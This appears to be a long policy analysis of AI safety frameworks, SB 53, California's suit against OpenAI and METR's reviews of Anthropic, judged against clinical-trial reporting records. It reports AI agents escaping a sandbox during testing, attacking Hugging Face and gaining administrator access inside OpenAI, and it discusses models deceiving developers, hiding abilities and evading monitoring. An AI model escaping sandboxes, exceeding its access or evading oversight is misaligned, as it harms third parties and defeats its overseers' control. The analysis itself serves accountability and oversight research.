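State officials concluded that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definitions suggest why. It recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

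- someone steals or tampers with model weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the law's thresholds for a catastrophe. The fourth kind comes closest to fitting, but the agents broke out during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the state would have had to show both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

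The duty to follow a published framework did not clearly apply either. OpenAI limited the Frontier Governance Framework to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that might circumvent oversight. The framework's security measures include running models "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning in isolation with limited access to outside networks. The agents got around these restrictions, but OpenAI could argue that it had the sandbox it promised and never promised that the sandbox would be impossible to defeat. Politico reported that the incident fell outside both the law's enforcement rules and its disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

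That August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor such models for conduct that could defeat a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but would not cover an attack on the developer itself. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. For such cases, OpenAI proposed stronger internal security but did not propose requiring developers to monitor for them.

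### The California lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack in September. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena served on September 30 and added that the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. That is the closest the office has publicly come to an inquiry under SB 53. By early December, it had announced no penalty under that law against any company.

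Bonta sued on November 16. The cover of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the civil code on public nuisances. It doesn't list SB 53, but that law could still enter the case indirectly, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute.

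Safety promises are nevertheless central to the suit. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The legal question is mainly whether OpenAI's promises misled people. A prosecutor using this approach can rely on promises made in a blog post or product page, even if they don't appear in an official framework. But the state has to prove that the public statements were deceptive or the conduct unfair, whereas under SB 53 it could simply compare the conduct with the published text.

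The complaint also shows how little the public can learn about broken safety promises without a subpoena. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The state says that even under subpoena, OpenAI supplied mostly public material and redacted messages. These are allegations, and OpenAI contests the lawsuit. It told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

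California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, or 40% of the maximum for a single serious violation of SB 53. Courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, which could produce a far larger sum given the size of OpenAI's audience. The state also wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. Those demands probably matter more to the company than the fines.

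Others have also relied on general laws. State attorneys general (2026) cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws when they wrote to OpenAI in August and told it to preserve its records. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business on November 12. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same statute as Bonta's first claim. Private groups had little choice but to use general laws, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

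### How the frameworks changed

Both companies have rewritten their frameworks several times and have usually published the changes. The table lists the revisions that most affect whether a promise could still be binding.

| Date | Document | Added | Dropped or made conditional | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.0 | Separate lists of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires | Repeat testing due every six months instead of every three. No more promise to define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, before training a model that needs ASL-3. | Short intervals led to rushed, weaker tests |
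| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | AI self-improvement as a category of its own | Persuasion dropped. Long-range autonomy moved to a research list without thresholds. Safeguards may be relaxed if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. | Usage rules suit persuasion better. The risks on the research list did not yet meet the criteria for formal tracking. |
| May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Nothing major | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights | A narrower scope for the security standard |
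| February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap, and outside review in some cases | The promise to stop if safeguards are not ready, which now depends on Anthropic's position in the race and the size of the risk | Pausing alone while rivals continue would not make the world safer |

When Anthropic released version 2.0, it also reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late under the old schedule. This is one of the few cases in which an AI company has publicly admitted missing a deadline in its own framework. The new version doubled the interval between tests. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since a rushed test may miss what a model can do. But trial sponsors can't extend their own reporting deadline after missing it, however good the reason.

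The May 2025 revision had the most convenient timing. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on May 14 and released Claude Opus 4 under it eight days later. By then it must have tested the model extensively, and it presumably knew the model might need ASL-3. Defending against a determined employee with legitimate access is very hard, so the original promise may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic revised it only when it was about to have to keep it.

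The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework had graded levels for model autonomy, as it did for cybersecurity. In April 2025, OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category but moved long-range autonomy to the research list. This change affected the GPT-5.3-Codex case ten months later, when OpenAI's defense depended on the condition of long-range autonomy, for which the company had no threshold or definitive test.

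Critics noted that OpenAI had "quietly dropped" manipulation from the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (Marchetti, 2026). "Quietly" is unfair, since OpenAI published the change and its reasons. The category returned in another form in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote partly to satisfy the EU's code of practice. The code names harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must address, but it left OpenAI to decide what to promise about it. OpenAI set no tiers for the category and wrote that monitoring after release may handle it better than testing beforehand.

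In the Preparedness Framework's clause about rivals, OpenAI wrote that before relaxing its safeguards it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders could see the public acknowledgment but would have to trust the company on the other three conditions.

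Anthropic's third version went furthest. Under the original 2023 policy, the company had to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new one commits it to delaying development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic judges both conditions itself, and if it thinks it is in second place, the policy does not commit it to delay. There is a serious argument for the change, because a pause by one careful company could hand the lead to less careful ones. But Anthropic already knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023. The additions are useful to outsiders, who can check whether Anthropic published its scheduled risk reports on time.

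### Revisions and outcome switching

A company that announces a revision to its framework and then follows the new text has not breached its framework. The COMPare study likewise did not count declared changes of outcome as breaches. Most of the revisions above easily meet this standard, and AI companies have declared their changes more reliably than the trial investigators in that study did.

AI companies compare less favorably on timing. Journal editors accept a declared change because readers can ask whether the investigators made it before seeing the data, and the registry's dated entries help answer that. AI companies publish the date of a revision but not when they first learned that the next model might trigger the old rule. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company revised its policy because it had learned something general about testing or because a particular model was about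 to fail.

SB 53 leaves this gap open because it gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. A company could revise its framework, launch a model under the new text the same day, and tell the public a month later. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the 30-day limit. Applying each revision only to models whose testing begins after it is published would close most of the gap, but it would also keep some bad rules in force for a few extra months.

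In the meantime, auditors could compare each model release with the framework in force when the company began testing the model, and separately with the first version the company published. Researchers should likewise compare a trial's enrollment with both its original and latest targets. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 as its framework then required, but it did not meet the first version's promise to define ASL-4 beforehand. Reporting only the first comparison would make Anthropic look better than the second would.

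Revising a promise can also make it impossible to test. After Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional, no future release could show whether it would have kept the original. That promise was probably the most expensive one in these frameworks to keep, and it is the one outsiders would most have liked to see tested.

### Decisions to hold back

Companies do sometimes delay or withhold models at real cost. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped plans to release a new Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). After the Hugging Face attack, the company also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. These actions fit its framework's rule against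 deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. Still, the public could see only that no model appeared. A withheld model may have been unsafe, unimpressive or too expensive to run, and the announcement would look the same in each case.

On September 4, the three state legislators who sponsored the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree to develop AI more slowly, with independent verification, until safety research caught up (Capitol Releases, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026).

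On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made promises on the company's behalf in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that no incident had prompted them. Outsiders could check some of the promises much more fully than others.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Outsiders can't check the delay because Anthropic doesn't publish when its training runs begin, and the data centers involved would be busy with other work anyway. Even someone who learned the start date would need the originally planned one to measure the delay. Employees and the companies that supply the computing power would know.

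Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Outsiders can tell when the pause ends, because a general release is public. But Anthropic decides when its filters have improved enough, and unless it publishes a measure and a target in advance, outsiders will not know whether it met the condition.

Anthropic's last promise is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Outsiders can't check this on their own, even though the exact number makes it look like the most testable of the three promises, because only the company records when a model was ready and when a researcher first used it for that purpose. Someone would also have to decide which work counts as capabilities research, since the same coding task might serve both a safety project and a product. Because Anthropic calls the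 wait an experiment, it could end the practice without breaking its word.

None of the three is enforceable under SB 53's duty to follow a framework unless Anthropic writes it into its compliance framework. If Anthropic described its conduct falsely, the state could still consider using the Act's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or the consumer law it has used against OpenAI. Either way, the attorney general would need records that only Anthropic has.

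## Who checks whether the published claims are true

Only Anthropic knows when it first used a new model for capabilities research, and a trial's sponsor often has the only complete set of patient data. Readers of either organization's public statements can ask whether it published what it was supposed to, whether the publication is complete, and whether it is true. Most audits of trial sponsors and AI companies have dealt with the first question, because anyone with an internet connection can check the answer. An auditor needs a standard listing what a document should contain to judge whether it is complete, and the records behind it to judge whether it is true.

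### What the registry's reviewers look for

National Library of Medicine staff review the results that sponsors submit to ClinicalTrials.gov. They look for apparent errors, missing information and entries that contradict each other. For example, they should return a submission that reports an average of 30 hours of sleep a day, or outcomes for 210 patients in a group of 200. Under the Final Rule, the sponsor then has 25 days to correct the results.

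The reviewers work from the submission and don't see patients' records. If 15 patients died and the sponsor consistently reports 12, the reviewers can't detect the error from the entry, so the review is better at catching careless sponsors than dishonest ones.

It has not guaranteed completeness either. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Dechartres, Bond and colleagues, 2016) examined 2,823 completed late-stage trials that had compared two groups to see whether one did better, drawn from the 17,536 studies that had posted results by June 2015. The 2007 law requires sponsors to post appropriate tests of statistical significance, which indicate whether chance could easily explain a difference. Only 1,400 of the trials (50%) gave a test result or an estimate of the treatment's effect for the first main outcome. Among the trials that the law seemed to cover,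 843 of 1,794 (47%) gave neither.

Trials without a posted test were less likely to have found a significant difference. Of the 1,400 trials with a posted test or estimate, 844 (60%) had found one. Dechartres and colleagues used the figures posted for each group to do the calculation for 929 of the others, and 342 of these (37%) were significant. Someone relying on the posted tests would therefore overestimate the share of trials that found a difference, which was 51% across all 2,329 trials with a usable figure.

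Dechartres and colleagues suspect that sponsors tend to post a test when they like the result, but differences between the trials probably explain part of the gap. The trials with posted tests were larger (a median of 270 participants against 156) and more often compared the treatment with a placebo or no treatment, and both features make a significant difference more likely. For the remaining 494 trials, outsiders couldn't do the calculation, most often because the sponsor had posted only percentages. The sample predates the Final Rule, so sponsors may post more complete results now.

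### Posted results, journal articles and FDA reviews

Researchers can test accuracy indirectly by comparing the registry with other accounts of the same trial. *Reporting Discrepancies Between the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database and Peer-Reviewed Publications* (Hartung and colleagues, 2014) compared registry entries with journal articles for 110 late-stage trials. In 22 trials (20%), the two gave different values for the main outcome. The number of patients with serious side effects differed in 38 trials, and the registry number was higher in 33 of them. Five articles reported no serious side effects in trials whose registry entries listed some.

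If a trial's registry entry and journal article disagree, at least one is wrong or the two used different counting methods, but the mismatch doesn't show which to believe. A match is also weak evidence that they are accurate, because the same organization usually wrote both from the same data. The registry seems to be the more complete source. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov and Published in Journals* (Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues, 2013) compared 202 trials and found complete information on serious side effects for 99% of them on the registry and 63% in the articles.

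FDA reviews are a much better test because the agency's statisticians can reanalyze the patient-level data companies submit with their applications. Dechartres and colleagues cite a study that found registry results largely agreed with the FDA's reports on newly approved drugs. This is reassuring, but those companies had a strong reason to be accurate because the FDA already had their data.

Even an accurate registry entry leaves out most of the evidence. The FDA has warned that summary results are only a portion of the data companies send it, and that people generally can't judge from them whether a product is safe or works.

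### What FDA inspectors see

FDA inspectors can check much more than the registry's reviewers can. They visit sponsors and trial sites and compare consent forms and patients' charts with what the sponsor reported.

Since the Final Rule took effect in 2017, inspectors have checked registry compliance too. In its 2024 reply to campaigners who wanted more enforcement letters, the FDA reported that it had conducted more than 430 such inspections by October 30, 2023 and had found few breaches. DeVito and colleagues had found during the same period that sponsors reported only 41% of due results on time. Several differences between inspections and public audits help to explain the contrast:

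- Many inspections concern products that companies want the FDA to approve. Sponsors of trials behind approvals report unusually well, as Zou and colleagues found.
- A company awaiting its first approval for a product can lawfully delay posting results. An inspector who arrives before the decision may find that nothing is due yet.
- The FDA writes that sponsors quickly fix most of the problems that inspectors find. A public audit still counts those results as late.
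- Auditors can mistake exempt trials for overdue ones, while FDA staff can check their confidential files. This probably explains little of the gap, since DeVito and colleagues left out the doubtful cases.

The FDA treats the small number of Pre-Notice letters that followed inspections as a sign of good compliance. It had sent about 130 Pre-Notices by the end of 2023, and fewer than 5% of them, or at most about six, came from inspections or complaints. But if inspectors usually get breaches fixed without a letter, the number of letters is a poor measure of how many breaches they found, a figure the agency has not published. Its own 2026 analysis found no results for 29.6% of the studies that were probably required to report them, so the inspected sponsors were evidently not typical.

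Reviews of AI companies could mislead in the same way, because companies volunteer for them. METR, the nonprofit that tracks published safety frameworks, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. All five published the framework they promised in Seoul, and no company that failed to do so is on the list.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No AI agency in the United States inspects developers as the FDA inspects trial sponsors. The closest substitute so far is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Unlike the scorecards built on public documents, these reviews drew on unpublished material. For the first, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In a March 2026 review, METR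 (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

In the next review, published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer as a negative one in a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR already thought the sample was too small to support much. The report had concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

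Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long and covered three threats, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. The section also includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. METR reviewed two sections of this report separately, with much less access for one than for the other.

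| METR's review | What METR saw | Where it agreed | Where it objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Risk was very low | The evidence presented didn't establish this, and the survey summary had an error |
| Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Risk was low as of July | The low risk was due mainly to limited abilities, and the report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment |
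| Automated research, August report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk was low as of July | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

METR published the second of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), on October 20. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

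For a forecast, METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the finding will stop being true as models improve, and it gives little support to the claim that the safeguards work. Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody can detect an omission like this without reading the longer version.

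The November review dealt with something closer to a promise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Developers normally decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, but here an outsider with access to internal data reached a less reassuring conclusion than the company. Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its previous risk report, so readers need to know which version applied.

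METR did not design these reviews to check whether Anthropic had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, so they don't verify that it did. A company can break a promise even when the risk is low, just as a sponsor can fail to post the results of a harmless trial. METR has also worked with OpenAI and found gaps in the system the company uses to monitor its AI agents, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

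### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

An outside reviewer's access is less useful if the company can control what the reviewer examines or reports. The table compares the main checkers of trial results with METR's two reviews of the August risk report.

| Checker | Who pays | What sets the scope | Who decides what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry reviewers | The US government | The Final Rule | NIH posts the sponsor's results |
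| FDA inspectors | The government, partly from industry fees | The FDA | The FDA, which has not published a count of registry breaches |
| METR, October 2026 | Donors, with free use of models from AI companies | One section of a report that Anthropic wrote | METR, but Anthropic could redact the review or veto it |
| METR, November 2026 | The same | Another section of that report, plus internal data | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |

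METR is more independent of AI companies in its funding than in what it can publish. It takes no money from them and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's business. But it uses a significant amount of free computing power from the companies it assesses, and some of its tests would become expensive if they stopped providing it.

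Anthropic made no redactions to the October review before publication, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback. The November review went with a longer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for it, because the company wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and how far its findings depended on the missing material.

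METR therefore saw more in its second review, but readers were shown less of the basis for the conclusions. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since details of how its models speed up research would help a rival. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts can't check which is best, so they have to trust METR's judgment, where before they had to trust Anthropic's.

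How far to trust METR as a check on Anthropic is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of them. He argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to step aside.

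The reviews published after his essay weaken part of the charge. METR published criticism of Anthropic shortly before the company sold shares to the public. His point about authority still holds. The FDA can fine a sponsor or refuse to approve its drug, though it has never fined one over the registry, whereas METR can only publish or withdraw. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

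Anthropic has since widened the arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Amodei had written in September that such evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". They could check the 14-day wait he promised in November if Anthropic lets them see when staff first used each new model.

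### Compliance reviews and audits

Homewood and colleagues proposed a more formal version of this job in 2025, in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. An independent party would assess whether a company is following its own framework, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also list drawbacks, including the expense, the risk that a reviewer leaks secrets, and damage to the company's reputation. A company would have to decide who conducts the review, what the reviewer sees, how the reviewer judges compliance, how much to disclose, what to do about the findings, and when to hold reviews. The paper offers a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each decision.

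In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had adopted its narrow reading of its framework before it tested the model. A compliance reviewer could ask for dated drafts, emails and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. These documents would support OpenAI if staff had settled on the narrow reading months before the tests, and its critics if the reading first appeared after the results.

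Such a review works only if the framework makes claims that someone can check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. She argues that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her objection applies most strongly to judgments of risk. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised on schedule and published the results.

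SB 53, California's main AI safety law, doesn't require anyone to check regularly whether companies' published claims are true. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It predicted that the state would act only in fairly egregious cases. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues calls the law a critical first step and says government bodies have the power to verify companies' claims, but concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The two accounts are compatible, since the attorney general may investigate but has no duty to check each company every year.

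The report's contributor list also shows that few people are qualified to check AI companies, and that the companies often want to hire them. Since finishing work on the report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another of its writers has joined the state office that receives companies' confidential risk summaries.

California started to regulate AI auditors on September 9, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 provides for independent organizations to verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A California Assembly analysis written before SB 813 passed described two sets of standards, one for meeting the state's legal requirements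 and a more demanding one for good safety practice. A California Senate analysis of AB 1405 described a state website, due by January 2027, where auditors would enroll and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct.

California's new AI laws don't seem to require developers to hire independent auditors yet, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests they do. Two months later, the state was still recommending mandatory oversight as something new. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

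The recommendations appeared on November 18, two days after the state sued OpenAI, in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). California's Government Operations Agency prepared them with advice from four outside experts. They would change SB 53's approach in several ways:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which now write their own.
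- Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification while training, developing and deploying a model.
- Companies would report more kinds of incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting a model down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

The baseline standards would also help auditors. An auditor who compares a company only with its own framework may have to approve a company that follows a vague or undemanding text. A common standard would let auditors apply the same test to every company, as the Final Rule lets them do with trial sponsors. But the state would first have to write that standard in terms they can check.

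The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Meanwhile, a developer in California can usually decline outside review.

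## A forecast for AI safety frameworks from the trial record

A forecaster can begin with a base rate, which is how often an event happened in comparable past cases. If sponsors posted results for 70 of the last 100 similar trials, 70% is a sensible first guess for the next one. The forecaster then raises or lowers that guess to account for how the new case differs. Starting from a base rate helps the forecaster avoid judging a company's promise by how sincere it sounds or by the latest scandal.

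The forecast depends heavily on the choice of cases. Audits of the same legal duty found reporting rates from 22% to 78%, depending on which trials the auditors counted and how long they waited. The adjustments are also judgments, but other people can dispute them if the forecaster states each one.

### Six events and their nearest trial figures

"Honored and verified" covers several events, and some can happen without the others. A developer could publish a thorough report without applying the safeguard it promised, or apply the safeguard without letting anyone check. The table lists the closest figure from the trial record for each event.

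| Event | Nearest trial figure | AI record so far |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes a framework | Companies registered all 41 approval trials that the 2007 law covered. Researchers registered 42% of trials published in 2018 before enrollment. | 60% of the Seoul signatories by the end of 2025 |
| Each release gets the promised report | 41% of results on time, or 66% for the busiest sponsors. 70% at any time, by the FDA's count. | Several late or missing reports, but no count of all releases |
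| The report is complete | 50% of late-stage trials with posted results gave a significance test or effect estimate for the main outcome | No comparable count |
| The developer applies the promised safeguard | Companies had completed 35% of FDA-required studies after about six years, and 86% of trials in another count | Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. Critics dispute OpenAI's conduct in 2026. |
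| An outsider confirms it | About 430 FDA inspections in nearly seven years | METR's reviews of Anthropic, which did not test compliance |
| A breach brings a penalty | No fines in almost 19 years | None under SB 53 in its first eleven months |

My forecast for reports starts from the 66% compliance rate of the busiest trial sponsors. The trial record offers no good match for safeguards, because the FDA sets the dates for the studies it orders, while a developer's duty to add safeguards usually starts with its own judgment.

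### Where AI developers differ from sponsors

Far fewer organizations make AI safety commitments than sponsor clinical trials, and people watch them far more closely. METR counted 12 developers with published frameworks in 2025, while the FDA contacted more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results on a single day in 2026. A sponsor with overdue results has had less than a 1% chance a year of receiving a Pre-Notice, whereas reporters were asking Google about its missing Gemini 2.5 Pro report within about two weeks of the release. That attention is a good reason to raise the estimates for frameworks and reports well above the sponsors' rates, but not the estimates for conduct inside the company. The small number of developers also makes any forecast less stable, since each is a twelfth of the total.

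Developers can also amend the rules they have to follow. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule just as it is about to matter, but a company that can do this will breach its text less often than a trial sponsor with a fixed one-year deadline. The forecast should therefore be higher for compliance with the text in force and lower for compliance with the promise as the company first made it.

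A strict rule can also distort the judgment of whether it applies. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but his account is still useful evidence given his role, and it describes a kind of breach that no reader of a system card could detect.

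I lowered several estimates because AI developers don't need product approval, and trial sponsors reported best when they needed something from the FDA. I expect AI developers to publish their reports on time, because outsiders notice a missing one, but I expect the reports to be less complete than the best trial results.

Rivalry lowers the estimate for safeguards much more than the one for reports. Reporting a trial costs about $5,000, and an AI developer can easily afford to publish a system card, but a safeguard can delay a product or use scarce computing power. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Drug companies race each other too, but a late registry entry doesn't slow a drug's launch.

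The last difference is that outsiders can check very little. Most promises in these frameworks have neither a published threshold nor a published score, so an outsider needs access to internal records to check them. xAI published both for one promise, and critics could find an apparent breach within days. According to Gallagher, a week after xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Frequent releases also make checking harder. OpenAI made three major releases within about three months in 2026, so a careful outside review of one model may appear after the next has replaced it.

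### Whether trials are the right comparison

Some readers will object that AI companies are nothing like trial sponsors. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, describes the differences. By its estimate, safety and quality account for 50 to 90% of drug companies' development costs but only a few percent of AI developers'. A drug trial involves contract research firms, ethics committees, safety boards and physicians, many of whom can lose their license or go to prison for misconduct, while an AI developer runs most tests itself. Drug trials also test whether a product harms the people who take it, whereas much of the concern about AI is that people will use a model to harm others.

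The essay also estimates the cost of testing AI to the standard of a clinical trial. A developer would need about 3,000 attempts, all unsuccessful, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 groups with a $1 million budget could get dangerous help from a model. At $1 million an attempt, the tests would cost $3 billion. The essay says that current tests use teams of three to ten experts. So even a complete system card published on time shows much less about a model than complete trial results show about a drug.

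These differences matter a great deal for judging whether a model is safe, but less for predicting whether a company will do what it said it would. The trial figures come from organizations that owe the public a document, hold most of the evidence themselves and face little risk of punishment. AI developers are in the same position. The exception is the difference in independent parties. A trial involves many people who could expose misconduct, while fewer outsiders are present inside AI companies, which supports lower estimates of compliance there.

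The objection is harder to answer for the most harmful breaches. A base rate counts every missing report equally, but one dangerous model released without its safeguards could do more harm than a hundred late system cards. A company is probably also most tempted to break its promise when a model is unusually capable, because it would then lose the most by delaying. The trial record partly supports this worry. Before the 2007 law, companies published every positive trial in one set of drug approvals but left about a third of the others unpublished. The estimates below describe ordinary releases and are probably too high for releases where a company would lose its lead by keeping the promise.

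Anyone who rejects clinical trials as a basis for this forecast has to find better cases, and there are few. The Seoul pledge produced 20 cases of a single promise, and the audit of the White House pledges measured disclosure as much as conduct. Gallagher prefers the example of financial auditing, in which a nonprofit board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. That is a good model for reform, but we can't learn much from it about companies that write their own standards and have no required auditor.

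### Five releases in a row

Suppose developers publish the promised report for 70.4% of releases, the FDA's figure for the share of trials with results. The chance that one company publishes it for all of its next five releases depends heavily on why some reports go unpublished.

If each release has an independent 70.4% chance of compliance, the company publishes all five reports with probability 0.704^5 ≈ 0.17, so it would probably miss at least one even with good intentions. If compliance is instead a fixed trait, so that 70.4% of companies always publish and the rest never do, the probability of publishing all five stays at about 0.70.

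Real companies are somewhere in between. Suppose that seven in ten comply 90% of the time and the other three comply 25% of the time. The average is still about 70%, but the chance of five in a row for a company picked at random is

0.7 × 0.9^5 + 0.3 × 0.25^5 ≈ 0.41.

In this case, the chance that a company publishes its second report rises to about 83% if it publishes the first and falls to about 40% if it doesn't.

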